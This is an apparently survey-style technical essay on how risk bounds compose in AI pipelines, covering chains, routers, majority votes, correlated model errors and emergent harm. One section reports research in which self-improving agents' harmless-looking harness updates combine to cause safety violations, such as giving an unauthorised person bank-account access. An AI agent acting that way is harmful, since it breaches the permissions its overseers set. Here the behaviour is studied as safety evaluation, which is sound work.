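Total variation treats two programs that differ only in a variable name as entirely different outputs. Priami's GenOS removes such differences by fixing an *observer*, a rule for what to record about each output. Two outputs are equivalent if their records match, and the distance between two distributions is the total variation between the probabilities they give to the equivalence classes.

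A stage is *compatible* with these equivalences if any two equivalent inputs give each class of outputs the same probability. Priami's Theorem 6 states that a compatible stage never increases the distance. This holds because merging equivalent inputs, and likewise equivalent outputs, turns a compatible stage into a Markov kernel on the classes.

Real stages may be only approximately compatible, so Priami defines a stage's *defect*, def(K), as the largest distance between its output distributions on two equivalent inputs. A code generator has a defect of 0.03 if rewording a request without changing its meaning can shift the probabilities of its output classes by at most 0.03. Theorem 7 is then

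d(output) ≤ d(input) + def(K),

and for a chain the final distance is at most the initial distance plus the sum of all the defects. This additive budget says how far two requests can drift apart inside the same pipeline. Priami also uses it to compare a workflow with a replacement. If the resulting bound is τ, no event that the observer can distinguish changes in probability by more than τ. For a baseline that gives harmful answers in 0.2% of runs and a τ of 3%, the replacement gives them in at most 3.2%, as long as the observer separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The guarantee is relative to the baseline, so the replacement may reproduce all of the baseline's errors. Priami treats correctness separately, with a theorem about a sound final checker.

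Priami shows that both ingredients of the proof are tight, because a stage that copies its input preserves the whole distance and a single stage can contribute its full defect. For several stages, the product formula gives a slightly smaller budget than the sum, but a better proof could not reduce the budget further without additional structure.

Priami also gives small counterexamples for cases where the assumptions fail. If a harmless rewording always changes the class of the generated program, no later theorem can restore the equivalence. And if a model service changes its behaviour after earlier calls, it isn't a kernel on prompts alone. Two prompts may then look equivalent in one order of calls but not in another, unless the audit includes memory, tool state and model version in the input.

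To test the definitions, Priami audited a small pipeline for writing sorting programs. The audit ran the pipeline's six Python programs on all 121 arrays of up to four elements from {−1, 0, 1}. One observer recorded only the returned array. A stricter one also recorded whether the program had changed its input. Only the stricter observer could distinguish a program that sorts a copy from one that overwrites its input.

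Three prompts for a sorted copy were worded differently, one of them in formal notation. All three led to the same probabilities: 60% for a correct copy, 15% for a correct sort that overwrites the input, 10% each for sorting in descending order and for dropping duplicates, and 5% for an incomplete sort. With a fourth prompt, a specification that allowed overwriting had a 5% probability, so the distance between the specifications was 0.05. Under that specification, the share of programs that overwrite the input rises from 15% to 70%. Since 5% of that 55-point increase is 2.75 points, the distance between the resulting programs was 0.0275.

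Priami then ran 20,000 random trials, half for non-expansiveness and half for the additive rule, and found no violations. In the non-expansiveness trials, stages shrank the distance to 34% of its original value on average, and to 94.7% in the worst trial. The trials check the software rather than the theorems, which already have proofs. The averages also don't show how real pipelines behave, because a stage that contracts strongly loses most of the information in its input, and a useful writer model has to distinguish between different questions.

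More importantly, Priami chose the pipeline's probabilities by hand and used no language model, so the audit does not measure how large the defects of real models are. Those defects are unlikely to be zero, because tests on FormalBench, a benchmark Priami cites, showed substantial instability when a task's wording changed but its meaning did not.

### The substitution bound for literature-review agents

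In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents that search for biomedical papers and write literature reviews. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance between paired outputs over all ways of pairing the outputs of two systems. Unlike total variation, it is small when reports change only slightly, so a stage can amplify it.

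Their theorem bounds the change in the final output when one system's stages replace another's. For two systems whose inputs differ by at most ε₀, the distance after n stages is at most

ε₀ ∏ⱼ Kⱼ + Σᵢ (εᵢ + ξᵢ) ∏_{j>i} Kⱼ.

If one system is the pipeline as intended and the other is the pipeline as built, this is the earlier bound with two additions, ε₀ and ξᵢ. The ξᵢ term allows for jumps. If a retriever keeps only the 50 highest-ranked papers, a tiny change in the scores can swap one paper for another, and no finite Lipschitz constant covers a jump of fixed size caused by an arbitrarily small change. For non-expansive stages, a corollary gives the bound ε₀ + Σᵢ (εᵢ + ξᵢ), so the errors again add.

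Han and colleagues could not test this theorem on published pipelines because the test requires running each stage on a chosen input. The pipelines' logs include intermediate results, but an outsider can't replace one and run the remaining stages from there. The researchers instead used artificial four-stage chains built from the structure of human-written reviews. The bound held for 95% of the chains at the first stage and for all of them at later stages, but it was loose. After the third stage, the observed distance was 0.26 and the bound was 0.98. After the fourth, the distance was 0.69 and the bound was 3.38, although the distance can't exceed 1.

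Han and colleagues tested how whole pipelines respond to different evidence. In 118 paired runs of four published pipelines, they compared reports based on the pipeline's own search results with reports based on a supplied reference list. The reports never differed by more than the evidence did, and the fitted constant relating the two differences was 0.89. But the evidence differed by at least 0.74 in every pair, on a scale capped at 1. The ratio of report difference to evidence difference therefore could not have exceeded 1.35, so the experiment could reveal little about how the pipelines treat small errors. To test smaller differences, Han and colleagues also built an agent whose stages accept chosen inputs, and they found a constant of 1.74 for its writing stage.

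Whether a writer counts as non-expansive can also depend on how much of its report the evaluator reads. When six published pipelines received identical material for their writing stages, 62 of the 100 runs used to fit the constant showed expansion at full length, but none did after the reports were cut to a common length.

### When distances do not add up

The sum entered the derivation through the triangle inequality, so a distance with a stronger inequality might avoid it. An *ultrametric* satisfies d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z)) for all x, y and z. Repeating the derivation with this inequality gives

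eᵢ ≤ max(εᵢ, Kᵢeᵢ₋₁).

If every Kᵢ is at most 1, then eᵢ ≤ max(εᵢ, eᵢ₋₁). Since e₀ = 0, this gives eₙ ≤ max(ε₁, …, εₙ), which is the maximum bound. The bound can fail if the metric is not an ultrametric or if some Kᵢ exceeds 1. For example, with K = 2 and five errors of 0.01, the final deviation can reach 0.16 even in an ultrametric.

A simple ultrametric on texts sets the distance between two different texts to 2^(−m), where m is the number of words they share before the first difference, and the distance between identical texts to 0. If x and y agree on their first m words, and y and z agree on their first n, then x and z agree on at least the smaller of m and n. The distance between x and z is therefore at most the larger of the other two distances.

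For endless streams of symbols, a stage is non-expansive under this distance exactly when it is *weakly causal*, meaning that its first n output symbols depend only on its first n input symbols (Ruess 2024, *Solving Causal Stream Inclusions*). A program that capitalises words as they arrive meets this condition, but a language model that reads a whole question before replying generally doesn't. If changing the last word of a 20-word question changes the first word of the answer, the distance grows from 2^(−19) to 1, a factor of 524,288.

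The prefix distance is also a poor measure of harm. The sentence "The claim that these two drugs are safe to take together is true" shares its first twelve words with the same sentence ending in "false". The distance between them is therefore 2^(−12), or about 0.0002, although giving the wrong one could send a patient to hospital. Two answers with the same meaning that begin with "Yes" and "Certainly" are at distance 1. A guarantee that the assistant stays within 2^(−12) of its intended answer would allow the dangerous mistake but rule out the harmless rewording.

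Ultrametrics are also used in arithmetic with p-adic numbers, where two numbers are close if a high power of a prime p divides their difference. In practice, step-by-step error tracking still overestimates the loss of precision in this arithmetic, so *Computations with p-adic numbers* (2017) calls it "too naive" to conclude from the strong inequality that rounding errors won't accumulate.

A better ultrametric for harm would still have a more basic problem. Under any ultrametric, the distance between the start and end of a series of steps is at most the largest single step. If every increase of 1 mg in a dose counted as a distance of at most 0.01, then 500 mg and 5,000 mg would also be within 0.01 of each other. Separating them requires a sharp boundary, say at 1,000 mg, with a distance of 1 between doses on opposite sides and 0.01 between different doses on the same side. This is a valid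 ultrametric, and it resembles a severity scale with fixed thresholds. But a stage that doubles a single dose to get the daily total would turn 499 mg and 501 mg, which are 0.01 apart, into 998 mg and 1,002 mg, which are 1 apart. That stage has a Lipschitz constant of 100, so the maximum bound no longer applies.

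## Routers, votes and parallel components

In a chain, any component's error can reach the customer. A router lets only one model answer each question, and a vote can overrule a model that is wrong, so both may be safer than a chain. Whether they satisfy the maximum bound depends on how they choose and on which errors their models share. Process theory gives a precise answer for the simplest cases.

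### Replacing the parts of a process

Gebler and colleagues measure how far a process deviates from a replacement for it. At every step a process can take certain actions, and each action leads to a probability distribution over what the process can do next. If one process can take an action that the other can't, their distance is 1. If both offer the same actions but then continue differently with some probability, the distance reflects that probability. For example, a process that should take one step and finish, but gets stuck after the step in 1% of runs, is at distance 0.01 from one that always finishes. When several actions are available, the distance depends on the action with the largest difference, not on an average over actions. (Gebler and colleagues also allow a discount that gives later differences less weight. The figures below use no discount unless stated.)

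Now replace both parts of a system, and let d₁ and d₂ be their distances from their replacements. A non-extensive combination keeps the change in the whole within the larger distance, and a non-expansive one within the sum. The limits for distances below 1 are:

| Combination | Largest possible deviation | If each part deviates by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two parts | max(d₁, d₂) | 1% |
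| Two parts in sequence or in parallel | d₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂ | 1.99% |
| One part repeated n times | 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ | 9.56% for n = 10 |
| One part repeated forever | 1 for any d above 0 | 100% |

For a choice between parts, the limit is still the maximum because only one part runs. In a sequence both run, and the second part's deviation matters whenever the first part has behaved as intended, which happens with probability 1 − d₁. Running the parts in parallel saves time but doesn't lower the limit for a sequence if the system needs both results. If the pharmacy assistant searched its leaflets and a drug database at the same time and relied on both, an error in either search could still spoil the answer.

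Gebler and colleagues also prove that these limits are tight by constructing, for any given distances, processes that reach them. In the construction for a sequence, each intended part takes one step and finishes, while the actual parts get stuck after their step with probabilities d₁ and d₂ respectively. Someone who knows only that each part deviates by 1% therefore can't guarantee a deviation below 1.99% for the sequence.

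### Components that run more than once

Even the sum bound can fail when a system repeats a component. An operator that repeats a single component has only one component distance, d, so the maximum and the sum are both d. If that component deviates by 1%, ten repetitions can deviate by 9.56%, which exceeds the sum because the sum includes d only once.

An agent that calls the same language model ten times is in this position. The remedy is to count calls instead of components, which gives a limit of 10%. Gebler and Tini (2014), in *Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators*, turn this counting into a general method. If a system without choices makes mᵢ copies of part i, and that part deviates by eᵢ, the system deviates by at most

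1 − (1 − e₁)^m₁ (1 − e₂)^m₂ … (1 − eₙ)^mₙ.

A system that runs a writer with a 1% deviation five times and a checker with a 0.5% deviation twice can therefore deviate by up to 5.85%. Adding the two components' figures without counting the repeated runs would give only 1.5%.

In a loop with no limit on its length, any positive deviation, however small, can eventually grow to 1, so counting calls doesn't help. Discounting later steps restores a finite bound. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, an endless loop deviates by at most ten times as much as the component it repeats. But such a discount would be hard to justify for an agent whose fiftieth action can do as much damage as its first.

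Copying can be worse than looping because the number of copies can double at each step. Gebler and colleagues analyse an operator modelled on the operating-system "fork" command, which splits one process into two. Suppose an agent hands its task to two copies of itself, and each copy does the same. After five rounds there are 32 copies, and a 1% deviation in each can become a 27.5% deviation in the whole system.

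### Routers

A router chooses between components, so the result for choice might seem to settle the matter. It does for a router that ignores the question. If such a router picks model i with probability wᵢ, and Rᵢ is that model's failure probability, the system's failure probability is

R = w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ ≤ max(R₁, …, Rₙ).

A router that sends a random 70% of questions to a model with a 1% risk and the rest to one with a 3% risk has a risk of 1.6%, the weighted average of the two. Gebler and colleagues also get a weighted average for a purely random choice between processes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* has a similar result for systems that average several models' output probabilities with fixed weights, but warns that the argument does not cover votes.

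The maximum bound also holds for the expected loss and the value-at-risk of a random router. It can fail for conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst runs. Suppose one model always causes a loss of 1, and another causes a loss of 10 in 1% of runs and no loss otherwise. Each has an average loss of 1 over its worst 10% of runs. A router that randomly picks each model half the time has a loss of 10 in 0.5% of runs and a loss of 1 in 50% of runs, so its average loss over its worst 10% of runs is 1.45.

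Most routers read the question before choosing a model, and for these the bound can also break when risk is simply the probability of failure. Suppose two models are tested on the same 10,000 questions. The first fails on 100 questions about children's doses, and the second fails on 100 questions about drug interactions, so each has a risk of 1%. If the router sends the dosing questions to the first model and the interaction questions to the second, the system fails on 200 questions, or 2%. The opposite assignment would reduce the failure rate to zero. In general, a router's failure rate lies between the rate at which all its models fail together and the rate at which at least one fails, so the sum of the models' risks is still an upper bound.

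The process-theory result does not contradict this, because its distance depends on the worst action. If we treat each question as a separate action, a model's distance from its intended behaviour is its deviation on its worst question, and a router's distance is at most the largest of its models' distances. The maximum bound also holds for failure probabilities if we define a model's risk as its highest failure probability on any single question. Whichever model the router picks for a question, the chance of failure is at most the largest of these risks.

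But in the example, each model always fails on its own 100 bad questions, so its worst-case risk is 100% and the bound is useless in practice. A compromise is to measure risk by topic. If every model fails on at most 3% of the questions in each topic, and the router chooses a model based only on the topic, the system fails at most 3% of the time.

Another repair uses the in-system failure rate. If model i receives a share vᵢ of the questions and fails on a fraction fᵢ of those it receives, then

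R = v₁f₁ + … + vₙfₙ ≤ max(f₁, …, fₙ).

If the router in the example sends half of all questions to each model, each model fails on 100 of the 5,000 it receives. Both in-system failure rates are 2%, and so is the system's risk. But these rates apply only to this router, so changing the router means measuring them again. A supplier's failure rate for all questions gives only a weak limit on the in-system rate, because a model that fails on 1% of all questions could fail on 10% of those it receives if the router sends it a tenth of the traffic.

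A router can also have the opposite problem and fail to exploit its models' strengths. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best single model was 92.3% accurate, and perfect routing would have added 4.4 percentage points. One router achieved 9% of that gain, and another sent every question to the best model and gained nothing. The other two lowered accuracy, the worse of them by 1.27 times the possible gain. Falling short of the best model doesn't breach the maximum bound, which only requires a system to be no riskier than its worst model. The results suggest that the text of a question contains little information about which model will answer it correctly.

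### Majority votes

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the system returns the majority answer. The vote fails if at least two models are wrong. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and all three with probability 0.01³. The system is then wrong 0.0298% of the time, about one thirty-third of a single model's risk.

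In the worst case, the vote fails on 1.5% of questions. Over 10,000 questions, the three models make 300 errors in total. A vote fails only if at least two models err, so at most 150 votes can fail. The vote reaches this limit if the first and second models err together on 50 questions, the first and third on another 50, and the second and third on another 50, which gives each model 100 errors.

A vote's failure rate can therefore exceed the maximum bound, but by less than a factor of 2. By the same counting argument, a majority of n voters, with n odd, fails at most 2n/(n + 1) times as often as its average member. For three voters, that factor is 1.5.

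A majority vote can be wrong more often than any of its voters, even without a contrived arrangement of errors. Suppose 1% of questions contain a trap, and each voter independently gets those questions wrong with probability 60% and all other questions right. Each voter is then wrong on 0.6% of questions. A vote of three is wrong on 0.648%, and as the panel grows, its error rate approaches 1%. This happens because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on the trap questions, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version for voters who share an influence, such as the question's wording. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

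How the errors overlap therefore matters more than how many voters there are. This table compares five patterns of error for three models that are each wrong 1% of the time:

| Pattern of errors | At least one wrong | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| Always in pairs | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Half common to all three, half separate | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
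| Always coincide | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In both the third and fourth rows, every pair of models is wrong together on 0.5% of questions, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.49, but the vote fails three times as often in one row as in the other. As in a chain, pairwise correlations don't determine the failure rate, a point that *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) and Chen both make about groups of models.

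The last column applies to a system that fails only if all its parts fail. For example, if any of several checkers can block a harmful answer, the answer gets through only when they all miss it. This can't happen more often than the best checker misses a harmful answer, so the system's risk is at most the *smallest* component risk, whether or not the components fail independently. This limit can be far above the risk under independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. They err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if not.

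The same arrangement can block more harmless answers, because any one checker can reject one by mistake. The checkers' rates of wrongful blocking can add up, as failure rates do in a chain.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. The votes of better models may therefore be less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*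 (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

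k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes, or about 2.6 here. Adding models can't raise that limit unless their errors are less correlated.

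Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the gap between prediction and result. The maximum bound held in this test, since the panel was wrong on 28.0% of items and its worst judge on 35.6%. But the panel was only about as accurate as its best judge, which was wrong on 28.2%.

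Correlation can be higher still when models judge uncertain events. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent.

A system that returns one of its models' answers, whether by router or by vote, fails on every question that all its models fail on, so those questions set a minimum for its risk. Chen put 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no system choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The minimum also depends on the form of the question. On 79 graduate-level science questions, it was practically zero when the models could pick from a list of answers. When Chen asked the same questions without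 the list, every model failed on ten.

Mixing models from different companies helps somewhat. In Chen's pool of 15, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. A majority vote of three models did worse on average than its best member, by 2 percentage points on the first set and 10 on the harder one, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. But when Chen compared models of similar quality, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

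Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation can have so little effect. They had pairs of models judge fixed statements, read the judgements from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes, and measured how often both models accepted the same false statement. That rate is the overlap in Li's formula for two-step chains, which equals the product of the models' individual error rates plus an amount proportional to the correlation ρ between their errors. The product remains even if ρ is zero, so a second checker's accuracy can matter more than who made it. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

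Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this must share an error. The fraction of statement pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on their joint error rate. The test misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a low result doesn't show that two models are independent.

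Some researchers are more optimistic about voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* acknowledges that models with overlapping training data can't be fully independent, but in its experiments, committees of different models had a low enough correlation for voting to help, mainly in tasks with a fixed set of answers. This is compatible with the other measurements, since voting can help even when it falls far short of what fully independent models would achieve. A safety calculation that assumes independence would need a much lower correlation.

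### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) relies on that figure. It describes a system from the company Lyzr that divides a task into small actions, runs each action several times, groups the results by meaning and returns an answer from the largest group. If each run is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five runs is wrong 0.116% of the time, and a majority of 13 about once in a million. The system is named after a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. The paper reports that the system meets this standard with up to 13 runs per action.

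They assume that runs with different random seeds make statistically independent errors. They argue that different seeds and sampling temperatures vary a model's output, and they cite a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on "self-consistency", a method that samples several lines of reasoning from one model and returns the most common answer. The method raised accuracy considerably on mathematics questions, which shows that the samples didn't always share their errors, but independence is a much stronger property. A new seed won't correct a falsehood that a model learned in training. When Chen sampled the best model in the pool repeatedly, the correlation between the samples' errors was 0.80.

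Patel and colleagues' own measurements also contradict strict independence. They report a correlation of 0.42 between runs, 0.18 with temperature variation, and 0.08 across model families. The last figure is far below the 0.38 to 0.46 that Kohli and Chen found across families. Small business tasks such as checking an invoice may produce fewer shared errors than exam questions do, but even 0.08 is too high for the 3.4-per-million target. For runs with error rate p and correlation ρ, Patel and colleagues give the limit

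P(vote wrong) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(vote wrong if independent) + ρp.

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.08, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Under Patel and colleagues' inequality, ρ must be at most about 0.00005 to guarantee 3.4 errors per million with 13 runs. They conclude instead that their design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, because an algebraic mistake makes their printed formula give one minus the correct value.

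The inequality doesn't give a reliable limit either, because it assumes that errors are independent or common to all runs. For the three models that always err in pairs, it gives a limit of 0.51%, but the vote fails 1.5% of the time.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share. Direct testing could replace the assumption of independence, but even a test that found no errors would need about 880,000 independent actions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3.4 per million.

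## Harms that appear only when components are combined

A composed system can cause harm even when no component makes a mistake, unlike in the failures of routers, votes and chains described above. Suppose one component of the pharmacy assistant advises on headaches and another on colds. The first recommends tablets totalling 3,000 mg of paracetamol a day, and the second recommends a cold remedy that provides 2,000 mg a day. Each component meets its specification because its recommendation is below the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg, but a customer who follows both takes 5,000 mg.

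*Emergent harm* is harm by the composed system in a run where every component meets its own specification. Suppose two components make recommendations that cause harm only when followed together. If 1% of customers receive and follow both, the system's risk is 1% and each component's risk is zero. The maximum and the sum of the component risks are also zero, so neither bounds the system's risk, even when multiplied by a safety factor.

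Boole's inequality remains true, but it limits the chance that some component fails, and harm can occur without a failure. For any system,

P(harm) ≤ P(some component fails) + P(harm although no component fails).

The sum bound covers only the first term on the right, so anyone who applies it to harm assumes that the second term is zero (the coverage condition).

Many safety properties, such as not leaking secrets, either hold or don't. We can assign a component or system a risk of 0 if it has the property and 1 if it doesn't. The maximum bound then means that a system built only from components with the property also has it. The sum bound is equivalent for these properties, because the component risks add up to 0 if every component has the property and to at least 1 otherwise.

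### A counterexample with three capabilities

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule produces its results only when all its prerequisites are present. A travel agent program, for example, can find the best price only once it has the customer's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels. A capability stays available once the system has it.

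The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in A. Computing it means starting with A and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose prerequisites are all present, until nothing new appears. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the program starts with two capabilities, reading the request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds it has twelve. The last one added is a discounted package, which requires flight booking, hotel booking and insurance together.

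Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | Yes |
| u₂ | u₂ | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

In the pharmacy example, u₁ is recommending the tablets, u₂ is recommending the cold remedy, and f is causing an overdose. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is already known in logic programming and computer security, and says the contribution is a precise version of it for AI agents.

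The counterexample needs a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule has just one, each capability in cl(A ∪ B) can be reached by a chain of rules from a single capability in A or B, so it is already in cl(A) or cl(B). Hence cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and combining two safe sets gives a safe set.

This argument assumes that every component faces the same rules, whether alone or in combination. Suppose instead that one component has capability u and brings the rule "u produces v", and another brings the rule "v produces f". Alone, the first component reaches only v, and the second can't use its rule because it doesn't have v. Together they reach f, even though each rule has only one prerequisite. Merging the lists of what each part can reach doesn't always solve the problem either. *Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) points out that a graph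 made by joining two smaller ones can contain connections that don't follow from the connections within each part. For instance, a route may cross from the first part into the second, return, and cross again. A valid component test therefore has to include the rules that the other components will bring, and a supplier often doesn't know what those components will be.

### Checking a team of agents

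Spera also gives a test for teams. A team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, which is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A team that has such a set is unsafe because extra capabilities never shrink the closure. Conversely, every unsafe team has such a set, because discarding the capabilities that the harm doesn't need leaves one.

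Spera proposes listing the minimal unsafe sets once and checking each new team against the list. Spera also argues that even recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast method. That is wrong unless all those problems have fast methods too, because this check is fast. For a set of ten capabilities, it takes eleven closures: one for the full set and one for each subset of nine. Each closure takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list.

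Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a very long time. If a harm requires twenty intermediate results and either of two capabilities can supply each one, there are more than a million such sets. Checking one particular team doesn't require the list, only a single closure of its pooled capabilities. The practical difficulty is that the rules may be incomplete. If nobody has recorded that the tablets and the cold remedy share an ingredient, the test will pass a dangerous team.

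### A theorem that contradicts the counterexample

Another theorem in the paper conflicts with its central result. It states that the number of capabilities gained is *submodular*, which means that gains diminish: a new capability never adds more to a larger set than it would add to a smaller one. Let G(B) be the number of capabilities that a system gains when someone adds the set B. For two additions, submodularity implies

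G({u₁, u₂}) ≤ G({u₁}) + G({u₂}).

In the three-capability example, a system with no capabilities gains one if u₁ or u₂ is added alone. Adding both gains three, because f appears as well. Since 3 is more than 1 + 1, the theorem is false. If it were true, the capabilities gained from a combination could never exceed the sum of those gained from each part alone.

The error also undermines a guarantee about choosing new capabilities one at a time, always taking the one with the largest immediate gain. Spera concludes from submodularity that this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. But suppose that two capabilities each unlock one more, while two others unlock nothing separately and 100 together. If only two can be chosen, the method selects the first pair, for a gain of 4 counting the pair itself. Choosing the second pair would have given a gain of 102. The non-compositionality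 theorem doesn't rely on submodularity, so the error doesn't affect it.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which AI agents used multiple tools to find out how often real tasks involve rules with several prerequisites. Of these runs, 383 contained at least one such rule (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3, a collection of runs with tools from 49 categories, and 36.5% in TaskBench, a benchmark for splitting tasks into steps.

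TaskBench came with dependency labels that people had checked. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies by looking for capabilities that required several others jointly. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench runs by hand, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error in the choice of runs, but not for any systematic tendency of the program to find too many or too few dependencies. The same team processed both datasets, and its planned replications on two other benchmarks were still pending in March 2026.

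The 42.6% figure measures joint dependencies, which can be harmless. For example, a program may need both flights and hotels before it can compare prices. Emergent harm also requires the rule to produce a forbidden result and its prerequisites to be spread across components that passed their checks separately. Measuring how often that happens requires running the combinations.

### Interacting updates to an agent's harness

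*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of harm in AI agents that revise their own *harness*, the software that gives a language model its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In one example, an update adds a person to a group of authorised users, and another gives that group access to a bank account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give that person access to the account.

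The researchers generated the updates with existing methods for self-improving agents, and none was designed by an attacker. The underlying model, Qwen3-32B, stayed the same. For each request and each pair of updates to different parts of the harness, they compared the agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They kept only the cases in which the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and able to do its task. They counted a joint failure when a safety violation appeared only with both updates and was supported by evidence from the agent's actions.

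For triples of updates, they tested all eight versions and kept only the cases in which every version except the full combination had passed.

| Test environment | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed jointly | Eligible triples | Triples that failed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | too few to analyse |
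| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In these 61 cases, every smaller combination passed and the full one failed. If risk means the observed outcome on the request tested, each component's risk is 0 and the system's risk is 1. These tests don't prove that the components have zero risk, since an update that behaved safely in one run might misbehave in another.

The percentages vary too much to serve as a general rate, and Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. The AgentDojo cases are all variants of one refund task and draw on a pool of eleven updates, so one combination can account for many failures. For Agent-SafetyBench, two failures in eleven cases are compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 52%, even if the cases are independent. The larger and more varied Agent Security Bench had the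 lowest rate. The experiment does show that ordinary updates can cause emergent harm without an attacker, and that testing all the pairs can miss a harm that needs three updates.

### Secure systems that leak once connected

Computer security researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) addressed whether secure systems remain secure when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example about systems that handle both secret and public messages. Such a system is *deducibility secure* if an outsider who sees only the public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

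System A receives secret messages and also sends them at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then announces whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received before stopping was "odd" or "even". An outsider who sees "odd" learns nothing about the messages received, because the messages A sent could have made any total odd or even. A is therefore secure on its own. So is System B, which works the same way except that it waits for a "stop" signal from outside.

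When the two systems are connected, each receives the other's secret messages, and B also receives A's stop signal. Each message between them adds one to both systems' counts. If no secret message arrives from elsewhere, both systems have the same total and make the same announcement. But if they exchange three messages and A also receives one from a secret user, A counts four and announces "even", while B counts three and announces "odd". An outsider who sees the mismatch can infer that at least one secret message came in. Both systems count the random messages that hid the secret in each system alone, so comparing the announcements cancels them out.

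Brackin and colleagues trace the leak to a weakness in B: a secret message just before the stop signal changes what B announces. They therefore use a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on any part of the system's state that affects its public behaviour. B fails this requirement. They prove that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system. If risk is measured only by whether a system violates restrictiveness, a composed system is therefore provably no riskier than its riskiest component.

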